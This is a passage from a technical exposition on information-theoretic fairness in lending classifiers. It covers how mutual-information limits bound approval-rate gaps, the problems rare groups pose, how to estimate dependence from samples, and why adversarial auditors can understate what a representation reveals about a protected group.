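Making predictions independent of the group overall does not guarantee separation either. The lender with equal approval rates had an I(Ŷ;Z) of zero but an I(Ŷ;Z|Y) of 0.055 nats. In practice, independence and separation can still improve together. When Kairouz and colleagues built a representation of the Adult data for demographic parity, the differences in error rates between the sexes also shrank. The smallest differences matched those of an earlier method designed for equalized odds. The researchers say more work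 is needed to understand when this happens.

Sufficiency has no comparable protection, so processing can destroy it. For the lender that predicts repayment perfectly, I(Y;Z|Ŷ) is zero. If the lender ignores those predictions and approves everyone, the decision explains none of the difference in repayment between the groups, and I(Y;Z|Ŷ) rises to 0.020 nats.

### Labels can hide what scores reveal

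The inequality does not work in reverse, so scores can identify the group even when the decisions based on them reveal nothing about it. Suppose that two groups are the same size, and that everyone in group A scores 0.6 and everyone in group B scores 0.9. A threshold of 0.5 approves everyone, so I(Ŷ;Z) is zero. But the scores identify the group, so I(S;Z) is 0.693 nats. If the lender later raises the threshold to 0.7, it will reject everyone in group A and approve everyone in group B. If it uses the scores to set interest rates, it will charge the two groups different rates.

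This matters because lenders change their thresholds. *Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022) shows with a credit example how the ratio between two groups' approval rates varies with the threshold. For the three-score lender above, group A's approval rate is 1.5 times group B's at a threshold of 0.5 and four times group B's at a threshold of 0.8.

Comparing average scores avoids choosing a threshold, but it can also miss a dependence, as in the earlier example where both groups averaged 0.5. In an extreme version of that example, everyone in group A scores 0.5, while half of group B scores 0 and the other half scores 1. The JSD between the average scores is still zero.

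If the lender approves each applicant with probability equal to their score, a group's average score is also its approval rate. The JSD between average scores is therefore I(Ŷ;Z) for one sampled decision, and cannot exceed I(S;Z). Applying a threshold of 0.4 to the same scores reveals more, 0.216 nats, because it approves everyone in group A and half of group B. Sampling two decisions for each applicant also gives 0.216 nats, because the two always agree in group B but agree only half the time in group A.

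*Retiring ΔDP* (2023) criticises measures based on average labels or average scores for this reason. It proposes two measures that compare the groups' whole score distributions, and each is zero only if the predictions are independent of the group at every threshold. For a yes-or-no outcome, equal approval rates at every threshold are enough to establish independence, because the same proportion of each group then scores above any given value, which makes the score distributions identical.

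### When the later user has another input

The theorem assumes that the later classifier gets all its information about an applicant from R. Its conclusion can fail badly if the classifier also has another input, W, even when W alone reveals nothing about the group.

Suppose that half of a bank's branches record group A as 1 and group B as 2, and the other half use the opposite codes. Each branch serves equal numbers from both groups. Neither the code nor the branch alone gives any information about an applicant's group, but together they identify it exactly. This is the "exclusive or" pattern again. If R is the code and W is the branch, then I(R;Z) and I(W;Z) are both zero, but I(R,W;Z) is 0.693 nats.

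The chain rule shows what the bank should have measured:

I(R,W;Z) = I(R;Z) + I(W;Z|R)

The last term measures how much the new input reveals about the group to someone who already has the representation. Testing the new input alone gives I(W;Z), which can be much smaller. An organisation that publishes a representation usually does not know what other data its users hold, so it cannot calculate I(W;Z|R).

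Separate decisions can combine in the same way. If the bank gives loans to applicants with code 1 and credit cards to applicants at branches that use the first coding system, each product has the same approval rate in both groups, but anyone who sees both decisions can identify the group. A bound on the full input (R,W) would cover the pair of decisions, while checking each decision separately would miss the leak.

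The assumption concerns only the information a later classifier receives about a new applicant, so training that classifier on data that includes people's groups does not break it. If the classifier receives only R, it cannot extract more than I(R;Z) about the group, even if it was trained specifically to identify the group.

### Joint and single attributes

The inequality can be applied to the group variable as well. Let Z₁ be sex and Z₂ be race. Sex is part of the combination of the two, so a representation cannot reveal more about sex than about the combination:

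I(R;Z₁,Z₂) = I(R;Z₁) + I(R;Z₂|Z₁) ≥ I(R;Z₁)

Swapping the two attributes gives the same result for race. A bound for the two attributes combined therefore also holds for each one alone. Kairouz and colleagues extend their proof to any subset of the protected attributes.

Separate bounds for each attribute do not cover their combination, as the earlier example of fairness gerrymandering showed. In the most extreme form, with four equally large subgroups, a lender approves all women from the ethnic majority and all men from the ethnic minority, and nobody else. The decisions still carry no information about either attribute alone, but they carry 0.693 nats about the combination.

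Kairouz and colleagues tested joint protection on the Adult data by hiding gender together with relationship status, which records, for example, whether someone is a husband. At the strongest setting, an adversary identified the combination correctly about 41% of the time, compared with 40% for always guessing the most common combination, a male husband. The result is encouraging, but it does not show that the information was close to zero, because a representation can change the odds considerably and still leave the same combination as the best guess for everyone.

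### Splits that nobody specified in advance

A classifier might approve men and women at equal rates overall but not within a particular region or occupation. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic prove that it is generally impossible to guarantee that a classifier treats groups equally no matter how someone later divides the population. In their result, the protected attribute is known in advance but the division is not.

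Let γ(X) be the probability that an applicant with input X belongs to group A, and let π_A be that group's overall share. T is any division of the applicants into two sets based on X. The result concerns the covariance between decision and group within each set, which is zero when the groups have equal approval rates there. For any classifier that makes yes-or-no decisions without randomness, the largest average size of this covariance over all possible splits satisfies

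max_T E|Cov(Ŷ, γ(X) | T)| ≥ ½ · E|γ(X) − π_A| · min{P(Ŷ=1), P(Ŷ=0)}

The right-hand side is zero only when either the input has no mutual information with the group, so that γ(X) always equals π_A, or the classifier makes the same decision for practically everyone.

The proof constructs a split that shows the difference. Suppose the application reveals the group, and the lender approves 250 of the 500 applicants in each group, which satisfies demographic parity. One set contains the approved applicants from A and the refused applicants from B, and the other contains everyone else. In the first set, the lender approves everyone from A and nobody from B. In the second set, it does the opposite. The covariance has a size of 0.25 in both sets, twice the formula's minimum of 0.125.

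This split is artificial because it uses the lender's own decisions to assign people to sets. Few people would demand equal approval rates within sets chosen that way. The theorem rules out guaranteeing parity for every possible split, but a lender could still satisfy parity within each region or occupation on a list agreed beforehand. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic conclude that the sets must be known in advance, and their algorithm for controlling the covariance requires them as input.

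The exception for inputs that reveal nothing follows from the data-processing inequality. The decision and the split both come from X, so together they cannot carry more information about the group than X does. If I(X;Z) is zero, the groups have equal approval rates within every such split. The same is true of a representation with I(R;Z) = 0 if the decision and the split both depend on R alone. Approval rates can still differ between groups within a split based on anything else, such as the true label.

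## How large a gap between groups can a small amount of information hide?

If a bank keeps I(R;Z) below 0.020 nats, the data-processing inequality ensures that no later decision based on R alone carries more than 0.020 nats of information about the group. Customers and courts, however, are more likely to ask about approval rates. The selection-rate gap, Δ, is the difference between two groups' rates of positive predictions. For the example lender, Δ is 0.2, or 20 percentage points. As Gupta and colleagues note, the data-processing inequality alone does not limit this gap, so converting nats into percentage points requires a second inequality.

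### From nats to percentage points

Pinsker's inequality relates the KL divergence, in nats, to total variation distance (TV):

KL(P‖Q) ≥ 2 · TV(P,Q)²

For yes-or-no decisions, the total variation distance between two groups is simply Δ. Since I(Ŷ;Z) is the average KL divergence from each group to the mixture, we need each group's distance from the mixture. If group A's share of the population is π, its approval rate differs from the overall rate by

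p_A − [πp_A + (1−π)p_B] = (1−π)(p_A − p_B)

Group A is therefore (1−π)Δ from the mixture, and by the same argument group B is πΔ from it. Applying Pinsker's inequality to each group and weighting by its share gives

I(Ŷ;Z) ≥ π · 2(1−π)²Δ² + (1−π) · 2π²Δ² = 2π(1−π)Δ²

and so

Δ ≤ √[ I(Ŷ;Z) / (2π(1−π)) ]

For groups of equal size, the right-hand side is √(2I). At 0.0201 nats, the example lender's gap can be at most 0.2007, barely above the true gap of 0.20.

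The derivation also works for a score or a representation, with total variation distance in place of Δ. A limit on I(R;Z) therefore limits the gap in every decision based on R alone. For the lender with three possible scores, I(S;Z) is 0.063 nats, so the bound rules out a gap above 36 points for any rule based on those scores alone. The largest gap such a rule can actually produce is 30 points.

The mutual information in the formula must be in nats, not bits. *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Hamman and Dutta, 2023) describes two banks that train a model together. The model refuses every customer at one bank, where 90% are women, and approves every customer at the other, where 90% are men. The approval rates for men and women differ by 80 percentage points, and the mutual information between gender and the model's decision is 0.53 bits, or 0.37 nats.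 Using the value in nats gives a limit of 86 points on the gap. Using 0.53 gives 103 points, which is useless as a limit because the gap can't exceed 100.

The limit is close to the truth for the example lender because its approval rates lie on either side of 50%. It can be much too generous when both rates are near 0% or 100%. These three lenders all reveal about 0.007 nats:

| Lender | Group shares | Approval rates | True gap | Largest gap the formula allows |
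|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very selective | 50%, 50% | 2%, 0% | 2 points | 12 points |
| Equal error rates | 50%, 50% | 56%, 44% | 12 points | 12 points |
| Rare group | 1%, 99% | 100%, 50% | 50 points | 59 points |

A given amount of information sets a maximum gap between the groups, and the true gap can be anywhere below it. Gupta and colleagues therefore overstate the link between information and parity when they describe it as one-to-one. A gap that is small in percentage points can also be large in relative terms, as with the very selective lender, which approves nobody in group B.

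### The theorem of Gupta and colleagues

Their Theorem 2 was, by their account, the first proof that limiting the information in a representation limits the gap. For two groups and any decision rule that uses only R,

I(R;Z) ≥ g(π,Δ) = (1−π) f(πΔ) + π f((1−π)Δ)

where

f(V) = max{ ln[(2+V)/(2−V)] − 2V/(2+V), V²/2 + V⁴/36 + V⁶/288 }

The function f comes from a 1975 paper by Toussaint. It gives a lower bound on the KL divergence between two distributions whose L1 distance is V. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all outcomes, which is twice the total variation distance. The term V²/2 is therefore the bound from Pinsker's inequality again, and the other terms tighten it when the distributions are far apart. Since g rises with Δ, an upper bound on the information also gives an upper bound on the gap, although one has to solve for it numerically.

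The L1 distance between the groups' representations is at least 2Δ, but the proof uses only the weaker bound of Δ. In the lender example, the decision distributions are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6). The gap is 0.2, and the L1 distance is 0.4 because approvals and refusals each differ by 0.2. The proof bounds the gap by the sum of the differences in probability over all values of R, both those more common in group A and those more common in group B. The gap can't exceed the sum over just one of these sets, which is half the total.

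The theorem is still true, but weaker than it needs to be. For small gaps, f(V) is close to V²/2, so using 2Δ in place of Δ makes the minimum information about four times as large. For the lender, the published formula gives a minimum of 0.0050 nats and the corrected one gives 0.0200. The true value is 0.0201. Given 0.0201 nats, the published formula allows a gap of up to 40 points, while the corrected one allows only 20.

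Luo, Hoag and Thomas (2023), in *Learning Fair Representations with High-Confidence Guarantees*, used the published formula on the Adult data, where the two sexes have shares of 0.668 and 0.332. To guarantee a gap of at most 0.2, they required I(R;Z) to be at most 0.0044 nats, although about 0.018 would have been enough. The resulting representations kept the gap near zero, far below the 0.2 limit, and predicted income relatively poorly. This was partly due to the formula and partly because the researchers could not compute I(R;Z) directly, so they constrained a larger quantity instead. In later experiments they loosened the constraint and gave up the formal guarantee.

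They also argue that the theorem itself is too conservative, citing a plot by Gupta and colleagues. At one point on the plot, the representation has about 0.035 nats of information and the gap is 0.15. They conclude that limiting the information to 0.035 nats is enough to keep the gap to 0.15, whereas the formula requires a limit of 0.0025 nats. Correcting the factor of two raises the formula's limit to about 0.010 nats, which removes part of the discrepancy. The rest is weak evidence against the theorem, because 0.15 is an observed gap and the theorem has to cover every possible decision rule. With Adult's group shares, a gap of 0.28 is still possible at 0.035 nats.

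In a follow-up paper, *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) certify the gap with an adversary instead of mutual information. They train the adversary to produce the largest gap it can, then measure that gap on separate data. Their guarantee assumes that the adversary is the best possible one. For yes-or-no decisions, the largest gap that any rule can produce from R is exactly the total variation distance between the groups' representations. A rule produces this gap by approving people whose value of R is more common in group A and refusing everyone else. The paper rejects total variation distance as an alternative on the grounds that no known function relates it to the gap, but the difficulty is in estimating the distance when R has many dimensions.

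For more than two groups, Gupta and colleagues define Δ as the largest gap between any two of them and prove that I(R;Z) ≥ f(αΔ), where α is the smallest group's share. Correcting the factor of two gives f(2αΔ), which can still be far below the true value. In the earlier example with four equal subgroups and approval rates of 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, the published formula gives 0.001 nats and the corrected one 0.005, but the mutual information between decisions and group is 0.020.

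A simple argument does better. Take the two groups with the largest gap, with shares π_i and π_j, and ignore everyone else. By the chain rule, the total information is at least π_i + π_j times the information within this pair. Applying the two-group formula to the pair gives

I(Ŷ;Z) ≥ 2π_iπ_jΔ² / (π_i + π_j)

For the four subgroups this is 0.010 nats, half the true value.

### The most information a gap can carry

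There is also a limit in the other direction. Let T be the total variation distance between two groups' predictions. We can split each group's distribution into a part that both groups share, with probability 1−T, and a remainder, with probability T, that does not overlap with the other group's remainder. Suppose someone tells the auditor which part a prediction came from. A prediction from the shared part reveals nothing about the group, and one from the remainder reveals it completely. Even with this help, the auditor learns only T · H(Z) on average, so

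2π(1−π)T² ≤ I(Ŷ;Z) ≤ H(Z) · T

For the lender, these limits are 0.020 and 0.139 nats. A yes-or-no decision cannot reach the upper limit. With groups of equal size and a 20-point gap, the information ranges from 0.020 nats, when the approval rates are 60% and 40%, to 0.075 nats, when they are 20% and 0%.

Total variation distance also determines how well an auditor can guess the group. The best strategy is to name the group in which the observed prediction is more common. For two equal groups, this is right with probability

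(1 + T)/2

which gives the familiar 60% for the lender's decisions and 65% for the three-score lender's scores. Since T is at most √(2I), a cap on information limits every auditor, however powerful. If a representation carries no more than 0.020 nats, nobody can use it alone to guess the group correctly more than 60% of the time.

### A limit for every bounded test

An auditor might do something other than guess the group, such as checking whether scores vary with a combination of race and age. Xu proves a bound that covers any such test. Let h be a function of the prediction and k a function of the group, both with bounded values. Then

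|Cov(h(Ŷ), k(Z))| ≤ max|h| · max|k| · √(2 I(Ŷ;Z))

The covariance of h and k is the average of their product under the actual joint distribution, minus what that average would be if prediction and group were independent. This difference is at most max|h| · max|k| times the L1 distance between the two distributions, which is at most √(2I) by Pinsker's inequality. The bound holds for all tests at once and for any number of classes or groups.

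To turn a covariance into a gap, we can use a theorem from Luo and colleagues. If decision and group are both coded as 0 or 1, then

Δ = |Cov(Ŷ,Z)| / Var(Z)

and Var(Z) is π(1−π). The lender's covariance is 0.05 and its variance is 0.25, which gives the gap of 0.20.

The coding matters when one combines these results. With values of 0 and 1, Xu's bound limits the lender's covariance to 0.2007, although it is only 0.05, and the resulting limit on the gap is 80 points. With values of +1 and −1, the covariance is 0.20 and the limit is still 0.2007, so the bound is almost exact. The limit on the gap then becomes

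Δ ≤ √(I/2) / (2π(1−π))

which is the bound that Hamman and Dutta prove. It equals √(2I) for equal groups. For unequal groups it is looser than the formula derived above, which applies Pinsker's inequality to each group separately. For the lender with a 1% group it gives 296 points, compared with 59.

Xu extends the bound to separation by applying it among people with the same true label and then averaging over labels. The average size of the covariance within a label is at most max|h| · max|k| · √(2 I(Ŷ;Z|Y)). As an average, it can hide a large covariance for an uncommon label. For the gap Δ_y among people with one particular label y, the Pinsker argument gives

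Δ_y ≤ √[ I(Ŷ;Z|Y) / (2P(y)π_y(1−π_y)) ]

where π_y is group A's share of the people with that label. The lender with equal approval rates has an I(Ŷ;Z|Y) of 0.055 nats. Half of its applicants would repay, and 60% of those are in group A, so the formula allows a gap of up to 48 points among repayers. The true gap is 17 points.

### Rare groups

A lender approves everyone in a group that makes up 1% of applicants, and half of everyone else. The gap in approval rates is 50 points, but I(Ŷ;Z) is only 0.0069 nats, about a third of its value for the example lender, whose gap is 20 points. An approval raises the chance that an applicant belongs to the rare group from 1% to 2%, and a refusal lowers it to zero. Most applicants are in the majority group either way, so the auditor learns little on average.

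Guessing accuracy does not reveal the gap between groups at all. An auditor who always guesses the majority group is right 99% of the time, and seeing the decision does not raise that accuracy.

Xu gives a more extreme example, where the prediction identifies a rare group perfectly. The correlation between prediction and group is 1, but the mutual information equals the group's entropy, which approaches zero as the group gets smaller. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, the information is only 0.056 nats, despite a gap of 100 percentage points between the groups. Xu uses this example to show why the bound on tests has to be scaled by the tests' largest values. Dividing by their standard deviations instead would give the correlation, which √(2I) does not bound.

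The formula for Δ includes the group's share, so it does not miss the danger, but it requires much stricter limits for small groups:

| Smaller group's share | Largest gap that 0.020 nats allows | Information limit that guarantees a gap of at most 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 points | 0.00125 nats |
| 25% | 23 points | 0.00094 nats |
| 10% | 33 points | 0.00045 nats |
| 5% | 46 points | 0.00024 nats |
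| 1% | no useful limit | 0.00005 nats |

A single cap of 0.020 nats for every protected attribute would therefore protect men and women reasonably well, but would barely protect a religious minority of 1%. Sampling error can easily exceed the smallest limits in the table.

One remedy is to give the groups equal weight. The Jensen-Shannon divergence for the lender with the rare group then rises from 0.0069 to 0.216 nats, more than ten times the example lender's 0.020. With equal weights, Δ is at most √(2 · JSD) whatever the groups' real sizes; here, that is 66 points. However, the result no longer describes a randomly chosen applicant.

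Dividing the information by H(Z) also helps. The lender with the rare group then scores 12% and the example lender 2.9%, which puts them in the right order. The correction weakens as the group gets smaller, because the information shrinks slightly faster than H(Z).

Another option is to keep the weights but report each group's KL divergence from the mixture separately. It is 0.683 nats for the 1% group and 0.00005 nats for everyone else. A group's approval rate can differ from the overall rate by at most √(KL/2). For the rare group this bound is 58 percentage points, and the true difference is 49.5. Unlike either version of the JSD, the separate terms show which group is treated unusually.

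### Limits that apply to every output

The remedies so far change how we combine the groups. Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025), in *On Information Theoretic Fairness With A Bounded Point-Wise Statistical Parity Constraint*, instead set a limit that every output must satisfy. For each value of the prediction, or of a representation, they compare the groups' shares among people with that value to their shares of the population:

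Σ_z [ (P(z|ŷ) − P(z)) / P(z) ]² ≤ ε²

By Bayes' rule, P(z|ŷ)/P(z) equals P(ŷ|z)/P(ŷ), so the sum adds up the squared relative differences between each group's rate and the overall rate. If the overall approval rate is 50.5% and the rare group's is 100%, the relative difference is 98%, however small the group is.

The paper calls this quantity χ², but the standard χ² divergence divides each squared difference by P(z) instead of P(z)², which gives small groups less weight. The paper's later derivations use the standard version. The two behave very differently, as the largest value over approvals and refusals shows for three lenders:

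| Lender | Standard χ² | Sum as the paper defines it |
|---|---|---|
| Example lender (60%, 40%) | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Rare group (100%, 50%) | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| Very selective (2%, 0%) | 1.00 | 2.00 |

Both versions detect the very selective lender. Its approvals identify the group with certainty, but mutual information gives them little weight because they are only 1% of decisions. However, the standard version rates the lender with the rare group as better than the example lender, so a limit on every output does not by itself protect a rare group. The same is true of per-output limits on total variation, which *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund, 2026) studies for privacy. If such a limit applies to the change in the groups' shares, the lender with the rare group scores at most 0.01 and the example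 lender 0.10.

Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund also mention a more direct limit from earlier work, which requires the probability of each output to differ by at most ε between any two groups. For a yes-or-no decision, this limits Δ regardless of group size. It is less useful for a representation with many values, because small differences can add up. If R has 100 values and the groups differ by one percentage point on each, a lender that approves the 50 values more common in group A creates a gap of 50 points. A limit on relative differences avoids this. If each group's probability of each value differs from the overall probability by at most 5% of that overall probability, then each group's approval rate differs from the overall approval rate by at most 5% of that overall rate, whichever values the lender approves.

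## How reliably can the dependence be measured from data?

The bounds so far assume that the lender knows the true probabilities. In practice, the lender has only a sample of applicants and must estimate the mutual information from it. How hard this is depends mostly on how many values each variable can take. Counting how often each combination of values occurs works well when there are few labels and groups, but it fails for a representation made of many continuous numbers, and every alternative needs further assumptions.

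### Counting labels and groups

The plug-in estimate puts observed frequencies into the formula for mutual information. For the example lender's 1,000 applicants, it gives 0.020 nats.

On average, this estimate is too high. Suppose a classifier approves each applicant with probability 50%, regardless of group, so the true value is zero. In a sample of 500 people from each group, the approval rates will still differ by chance. The estimate cannot be negative, so a chance difference in either direction raises it. If the approval rates differ by a small amount Δ, the estimate here is about Δ²/2. The average of Δ² is 0.25/500 + 0.25/500 = 0.001, so the average estimate is about 0.0005 nats.

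Conditioning on the true label splits the same people into smaller sets, which makes chance differences larger. Xu gives the bias of the plug-in estimate of I(Ŷ;Z|Y) from n people as approximately

K_Y (K_Ŷ − 1)(K_Z − 1) / (2n)

where K_Y, K_Ŷ and K_Z are the numbers of possible labels, predictions and groups. The sample sizes in the last two rows below come from Xu's experiments on predicting occupation from US census data.

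| Labels, predictions, groups | People | Approximate bias |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 1,000 | 0.001 nats |
| 20, 20, 9 | 2,500 | 0.61 nats |
| 20, 20, 9 | 576,000 | 0.003 nats |

The formula is accurate only for large samples. With 20 labels, 20 predictions and nine groups, there are 3,600 possible combinations, so a sample of 2,500 people leaves many of them empty. The figure of 0.61 nats therefore shows only that much of the estimate could be noise. The formula is more reliable with 576,000 people, an average of 160 per combination.

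It also assumes that every combination of prediction and group can occur for every label. The lender that predicts repayment perfectly breaks this assumption because it never refuses a repayer. Its plug-in estimate of I(Ŷ;Z|Y) equals the true value, zero, in every sample, so the estimate has no bias.

Xu calls the estimate conservative because it overstates the violation on average, but a single sample can still understate it. For the example lender and 1,000 applicants, the standard error is about 0.006 nats, twelve times the bias, so about 95% of samples would give estimates between 0.008 and 0.033 nats. Bias matters more when the true dependence is close to zero or there are many combinations to count.

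Bias can also distort comparisons. Dividing the same 1,000 people into 16 subgroups instead of two raises the bias in I(Ŷ;Z) from 0.0005 to 0.0075 nats, even if the classifier treats everyone alike. An analyst can check for this by randomly shuffling the group labels among people with the same true label and recomputing I(Ŷ;Z|Y). Shuffling removes any real dependence, so the recomputed values reflect chance alone.

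Xu also uses the estimate as a training penalty, computed on small batches of data. In a batch of 100 people with two labels, two predictions and two groups, the formula gives a bias of 0.01 nats, and averaging over many batches does not remove it. But the formula applies only to estimates based on counts. Xu's version should be less noisy because it averages the model's probabilities instead of counting sampled labels. If every applicant had a score of 0.5, the averages would be equal in both groups and the estimate would be exactly zero.

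### Why a failed auditor proves nothing

Counting fails when the representation R consists of continuous numbers. Every applicant in the sample then has a different value of R, so each value occurs in only one group. The plug-in estimate therefore equals its maximum, H(Z), as it would if R identified the group perfectly, even if R is pure noise. Analysts could instead estimate the distribution of R in each group, but Xu notes that the error of general-purpose methods typically grows very quickly with the number of dimensions.

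A common alternative is to train an auditor that takes R and outputs a probability q(z|R) for each group. Its cross-entropy is the average of −ln q(Z|R), which is low when the auditor gives a high probability to the correct group. It splits into two parts:

cross-entropy = H(Z|R) + average KL divergence from the true P(Z|R) to q(Z|R)

The KL divergence is never negative, so the cross-entropy is at least H(Z|R). Since I(R;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|R), it follows that

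I(R;Z) ≥ H(Z) − cross-entropy

The two sides are equal only if the auditor's probabilities are exactly right. For example, the lender's three scores carry 0.063 nats about the group. An auditor who gives group A a probability of 60% for every score above 0.5, and 40% otherwise, finds 0.020 nats, and one who always answers 50% finds none.

A successful auditor is therefore evidence of dependence. If the groups are the same size and an auditor predicts group membership correctly 65% of the time, the total variation distance is at least 0.3 and I(R;Z) is at least 0.045 nats. If the auditor fails, that doesn't set an upper limit on the information. The lower limit is valid only if the analyst tests the auditor on people outside its training data, because an auditor that has memorised its training examples can have a cross-entropy near zero on them.

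In adversarial training, an encoder learns to defeat an auditor. Gupta and colleagues identify a fundamental problem with this approach: the encoder reduces a lower bound on the information, and the true value can remain far above it. In practice, most methods also update the auditor for only one or a few steps at a time, so it may not even be the best auditor of its type.

Gupta and colleagues showed in experiments on the Adult income data that an auditor can badly underestimate how much a representation reveals. They examined two adversarial methods, Adversarial Forgetting and MaxEnt-ARL, whose developers had reported that the representations revealed almost nothing about gender. They trained a classifier with the same architecture as the original adversary, and it could not predict gender from the raw representations. After they applied standard scaling, which subtracts each coordinate's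 mean and divides by its standard deviation, the same classifier could predict gender easily.

Standard scaling is reversible, so it cannot have added information about gender. The information was already there in a form that the classifier had failed to learn from. For example, a coordinate might be 0.0001 for men and 0.0002 for women. This would identify gender perfectly, but the difference is so small that a neural network might barely respond to it during training. Adding a similar scaling step inside the adversary made little difference to the results, so the encoder could still hide information from an adversary that rescaled its input.

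This matters because developers often scale their data before training a classifier. Some of the supposedly clean representations led to larger gaps in predicted income between men and women than a model trained without a fairness constraint did.

### An upper bound from the encoder

To certify that a representation reveals little, an analyst needs an upper bound. Gupta and colleagues obtain one from the chain rule, which gives two expressions for the information that R carries about the input and the group together:

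I(R;X) + I(R;Z|X) = I(R;Z) + I(R;X|Z)

The encoder computes R from X and random noise, so someone who knows X learns nothing more about the group from R. I(R;Z|X) is therefore zero, and

I(R;Z) = I(R;X) − I(R;X|Z)

The information R reveals about the group, I(R;Z), equals what R reveals about the application, I(R;X), minus what it reveals about differences between applicants in the same group, I(R;X|Z). An upper bound on I(R;X) and a lower bound on I(R;X|Z) therefore give an upper bound on I(R;Z).

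The bound on I(R;X) uses the compensation identity from the first section, with each application in the role of a group. For any fixed reference distribution Q,

I(R;X) ≤ average over applications of KL(P(R|X)‖Q)

Gupta and colleagues use an encoder that outputs a mean and a variance for each coordinate and draws R from the corresponding normal distribution. If Q is a standard normal distribution, a formula gives the exact KL divergence for each applicant. Suppose R is a single number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.2 for everyone in group A and −0.2 for everyone in group B. The KL divergence is then 0.02 nats for every applicant, so R carries at most 0.02 nats of information about the group.

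Now suppose the encoder adds a second number that carries one nat of information about income and is independent of the group. The upper bound on I(R;X) rises to at least 1.02 nats, although R still reveals at most 0.02 nats about the group. To remove the excess from the bound, the analyst has to show that about one nat of the information in R distinguishes applicants within the same group.

For this, Gupta and colleagues use a contrastive estimate. They take one applicant's input and M representations from that applicant's group, one of which is the applicant's own. A trained function f scores how well each representation r_j matches the input x, and the lower bound is the average of

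ln [ e^{f(r,x)} / ((1/M) Σ_j e^{f(r_j,x)}) ]

where r is the applicant's own representation. The expression is large when f picks out the correct match, but it can never exceed ln M. With 500 candidates, the most it can establish is 6.2 nats. If R really carried 10 nats about differences within each group, the resulting upper bound on I(R;Z) would be at least 3.8 nats, which is useless for a two-valued group whose entropy is at most 0.693 nats.

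A more serious problem, which Luo and colleagues found in 2023, is that the estimated upper bound can fall below the true information. They attribute this to using the same dataset for the applicant's own representation and for the alternatives, which makes the estimates dependent. In their tests, this tended to overestimate I(R;X|Z) and hence underestimate I(R;Z). Gupta and colleagues also give I(R;X|Z) twice its proper weight in most of their experiments because this improved the results. With that weight, the expression estimates I(R;Z) − I(R;X|Z), which is not an upper bound on I(R;Z). It may still be useful for training, but not for certifying the finished representation.

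### What no method can establish from samples alone

A better estimator would not remove all of these difficulties. McAllester and Stratos (2020) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that a lower bound on mutual information computed from N samples cannot exceed roughly 2 ln N nats if it must hold with high confidence for every possible distribution.

The argument resembles the birthday problem. Suppose each applicant has a random code, and two databases store identical copies of it. The information one copy carries about the other equals the entropy of the code. If there are many more than N² possible codes, a sample of N people will probably contain no repeats. The sample then looks the same whether there are a few times N² codes or vastly more. A lower bound valid in both cases cannot exceed the entropy in the smaller case, which is slightly above 2 ln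 N. For 1,000 people, 2 ln N is about 14 nats.

This limit affects the upper bound of Gupta and colleagues, which depends on a lower bound for I(R;X|Z). I(R;X|Z) can be much larger than 14 nats when the encoder keeps a lot of detail. The limit does not affect a lower bound on I(R;Z) for two groups, because I(R;Z) is then at most 0.693 nats.

A similar argument shows that samples of R and Z alone cannot give an upper bound on I(R;Z) when R is continuous. Suppose half of all possible codes, chosen at random, belong to group A and the rest to group B. The code then determines the group. But if no code appears twice in the sample, no test can distinguish the data from data in which code and group are independent. Any valid upper bound must therefore use extra knowledge, such as the encoder's known noise distribution or an assumption that similar codes have similar chances of belonging to each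 group.

Conditional independence is even harder to test when the conditioning variable is continuous. *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure* (Shah and Peters, 2020) proves a limit that applies to continuous variables in general. If a test has a false-alarm rate of at most 5% under every conditionally independent distribution, it detects any given dependence at most 5% of the time, which is no better than raising an alarm at random.

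Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a lender's decisions depend on group membership among people with exactly the same income, but no two applicants in the sample have the same income. Comparing applicants within income bands can make the decisions appear to depend on group when they don't. If the lender approves everyone above a certain income and group A tends to earn more within each band, the groups' approval rates will differ in the band containing the cutoff, even though the lender uses only income. The lower digits of income could also, in principle, encode both the group and the decision. Exact income would then fully explain the decisions, but no finite sample could distinguish this from real discrimination.

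The encoding example is far-fetched, and an analyst can rule it out by assuming that approval rates and group shares change smoothly with income. The theorem shows that some assumption of this kind is necessary. When the true label has only a few values, as in Xu's setting, the analyst can compare many people with the same label, so the problem does not arise.

### Building a high-confidence certificate

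A certificate should also account for sampling error. Luo and colleagues let the user choose a maximum gap, ε, and a maximum probability of failure, δ. Their procedure should return either a representation whose gap exceeds ε with probability at most δ, or "No Solution Found".

The method splits the data in two, trains an encoder on one part, and tests it once on the other. The 2023 version tests an upper bound on I(R;Z). It calculates a KL divergence for each person in the test set, then uses Student's t-test to find a value that the true average is unlikely to exceed. The encoder passes if this value is below the information limit for the chosen gap. If it fails, the method does not test another encoder on the same people, because repeated attempts would eventually produce a pass by luck.

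During training, the algorithm also predicts whether an encoder will pass the test. It reuses the same training data many times to do this, which makes the prediction too optimistic, so Luo and colleagues doubled the width of the confidence interval at this stage. In the Adult experiment from the previous section, they trained 60 encoders on samples of different sizes, with δ = 0.1. All 60 passed the test, and fewer than 10% exceeded the permitted gap of 20 percentage points.

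The upper bound in this test includes everything R reveals about the application, so an encoder had to discard much useful information to pass. For their later experiments, they set looser limits based on the gaps they had observed in other representations. On Adult, they set the limit at 0.32 nats for a permitted gap of 8 percentage points. The gap stayed within 8 points in at least 90% of trials, but this was observed only for the classifiers they tested. With Adult's group shares, Pinsker's inequality would allow a gap of up to 85 points at 0.32 nats.

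In the 2025 version, Luo and colleagues test a trained adversary's gap rather than the information bound. Each pair of people in the test set, one from each group, provides an estimate of this gap. The t-test turns these estimates into a confidence interval, and the encoder passes if the whole interval is within ε of zero.

The size of the test set limits how small a gap this method can certify. Suppose the test set has 800 pairs and the adversary assigns half of the people to each group. With δ = 0.1, the interval extends about 4 percentage points on either side of the observed gap. The observed gap would therefore have to be below 1 point for the method to certify a maximum gap of 5 points. The t-test assumes that the average estimate is approximately normally distributed, which is reasonable for a large sample. Hoeffding's inequality doesn't require this assumption, but it gives a margin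 of almost 9 points in the same example. Luo and colleagues tried it and found it too conservative to be useful.

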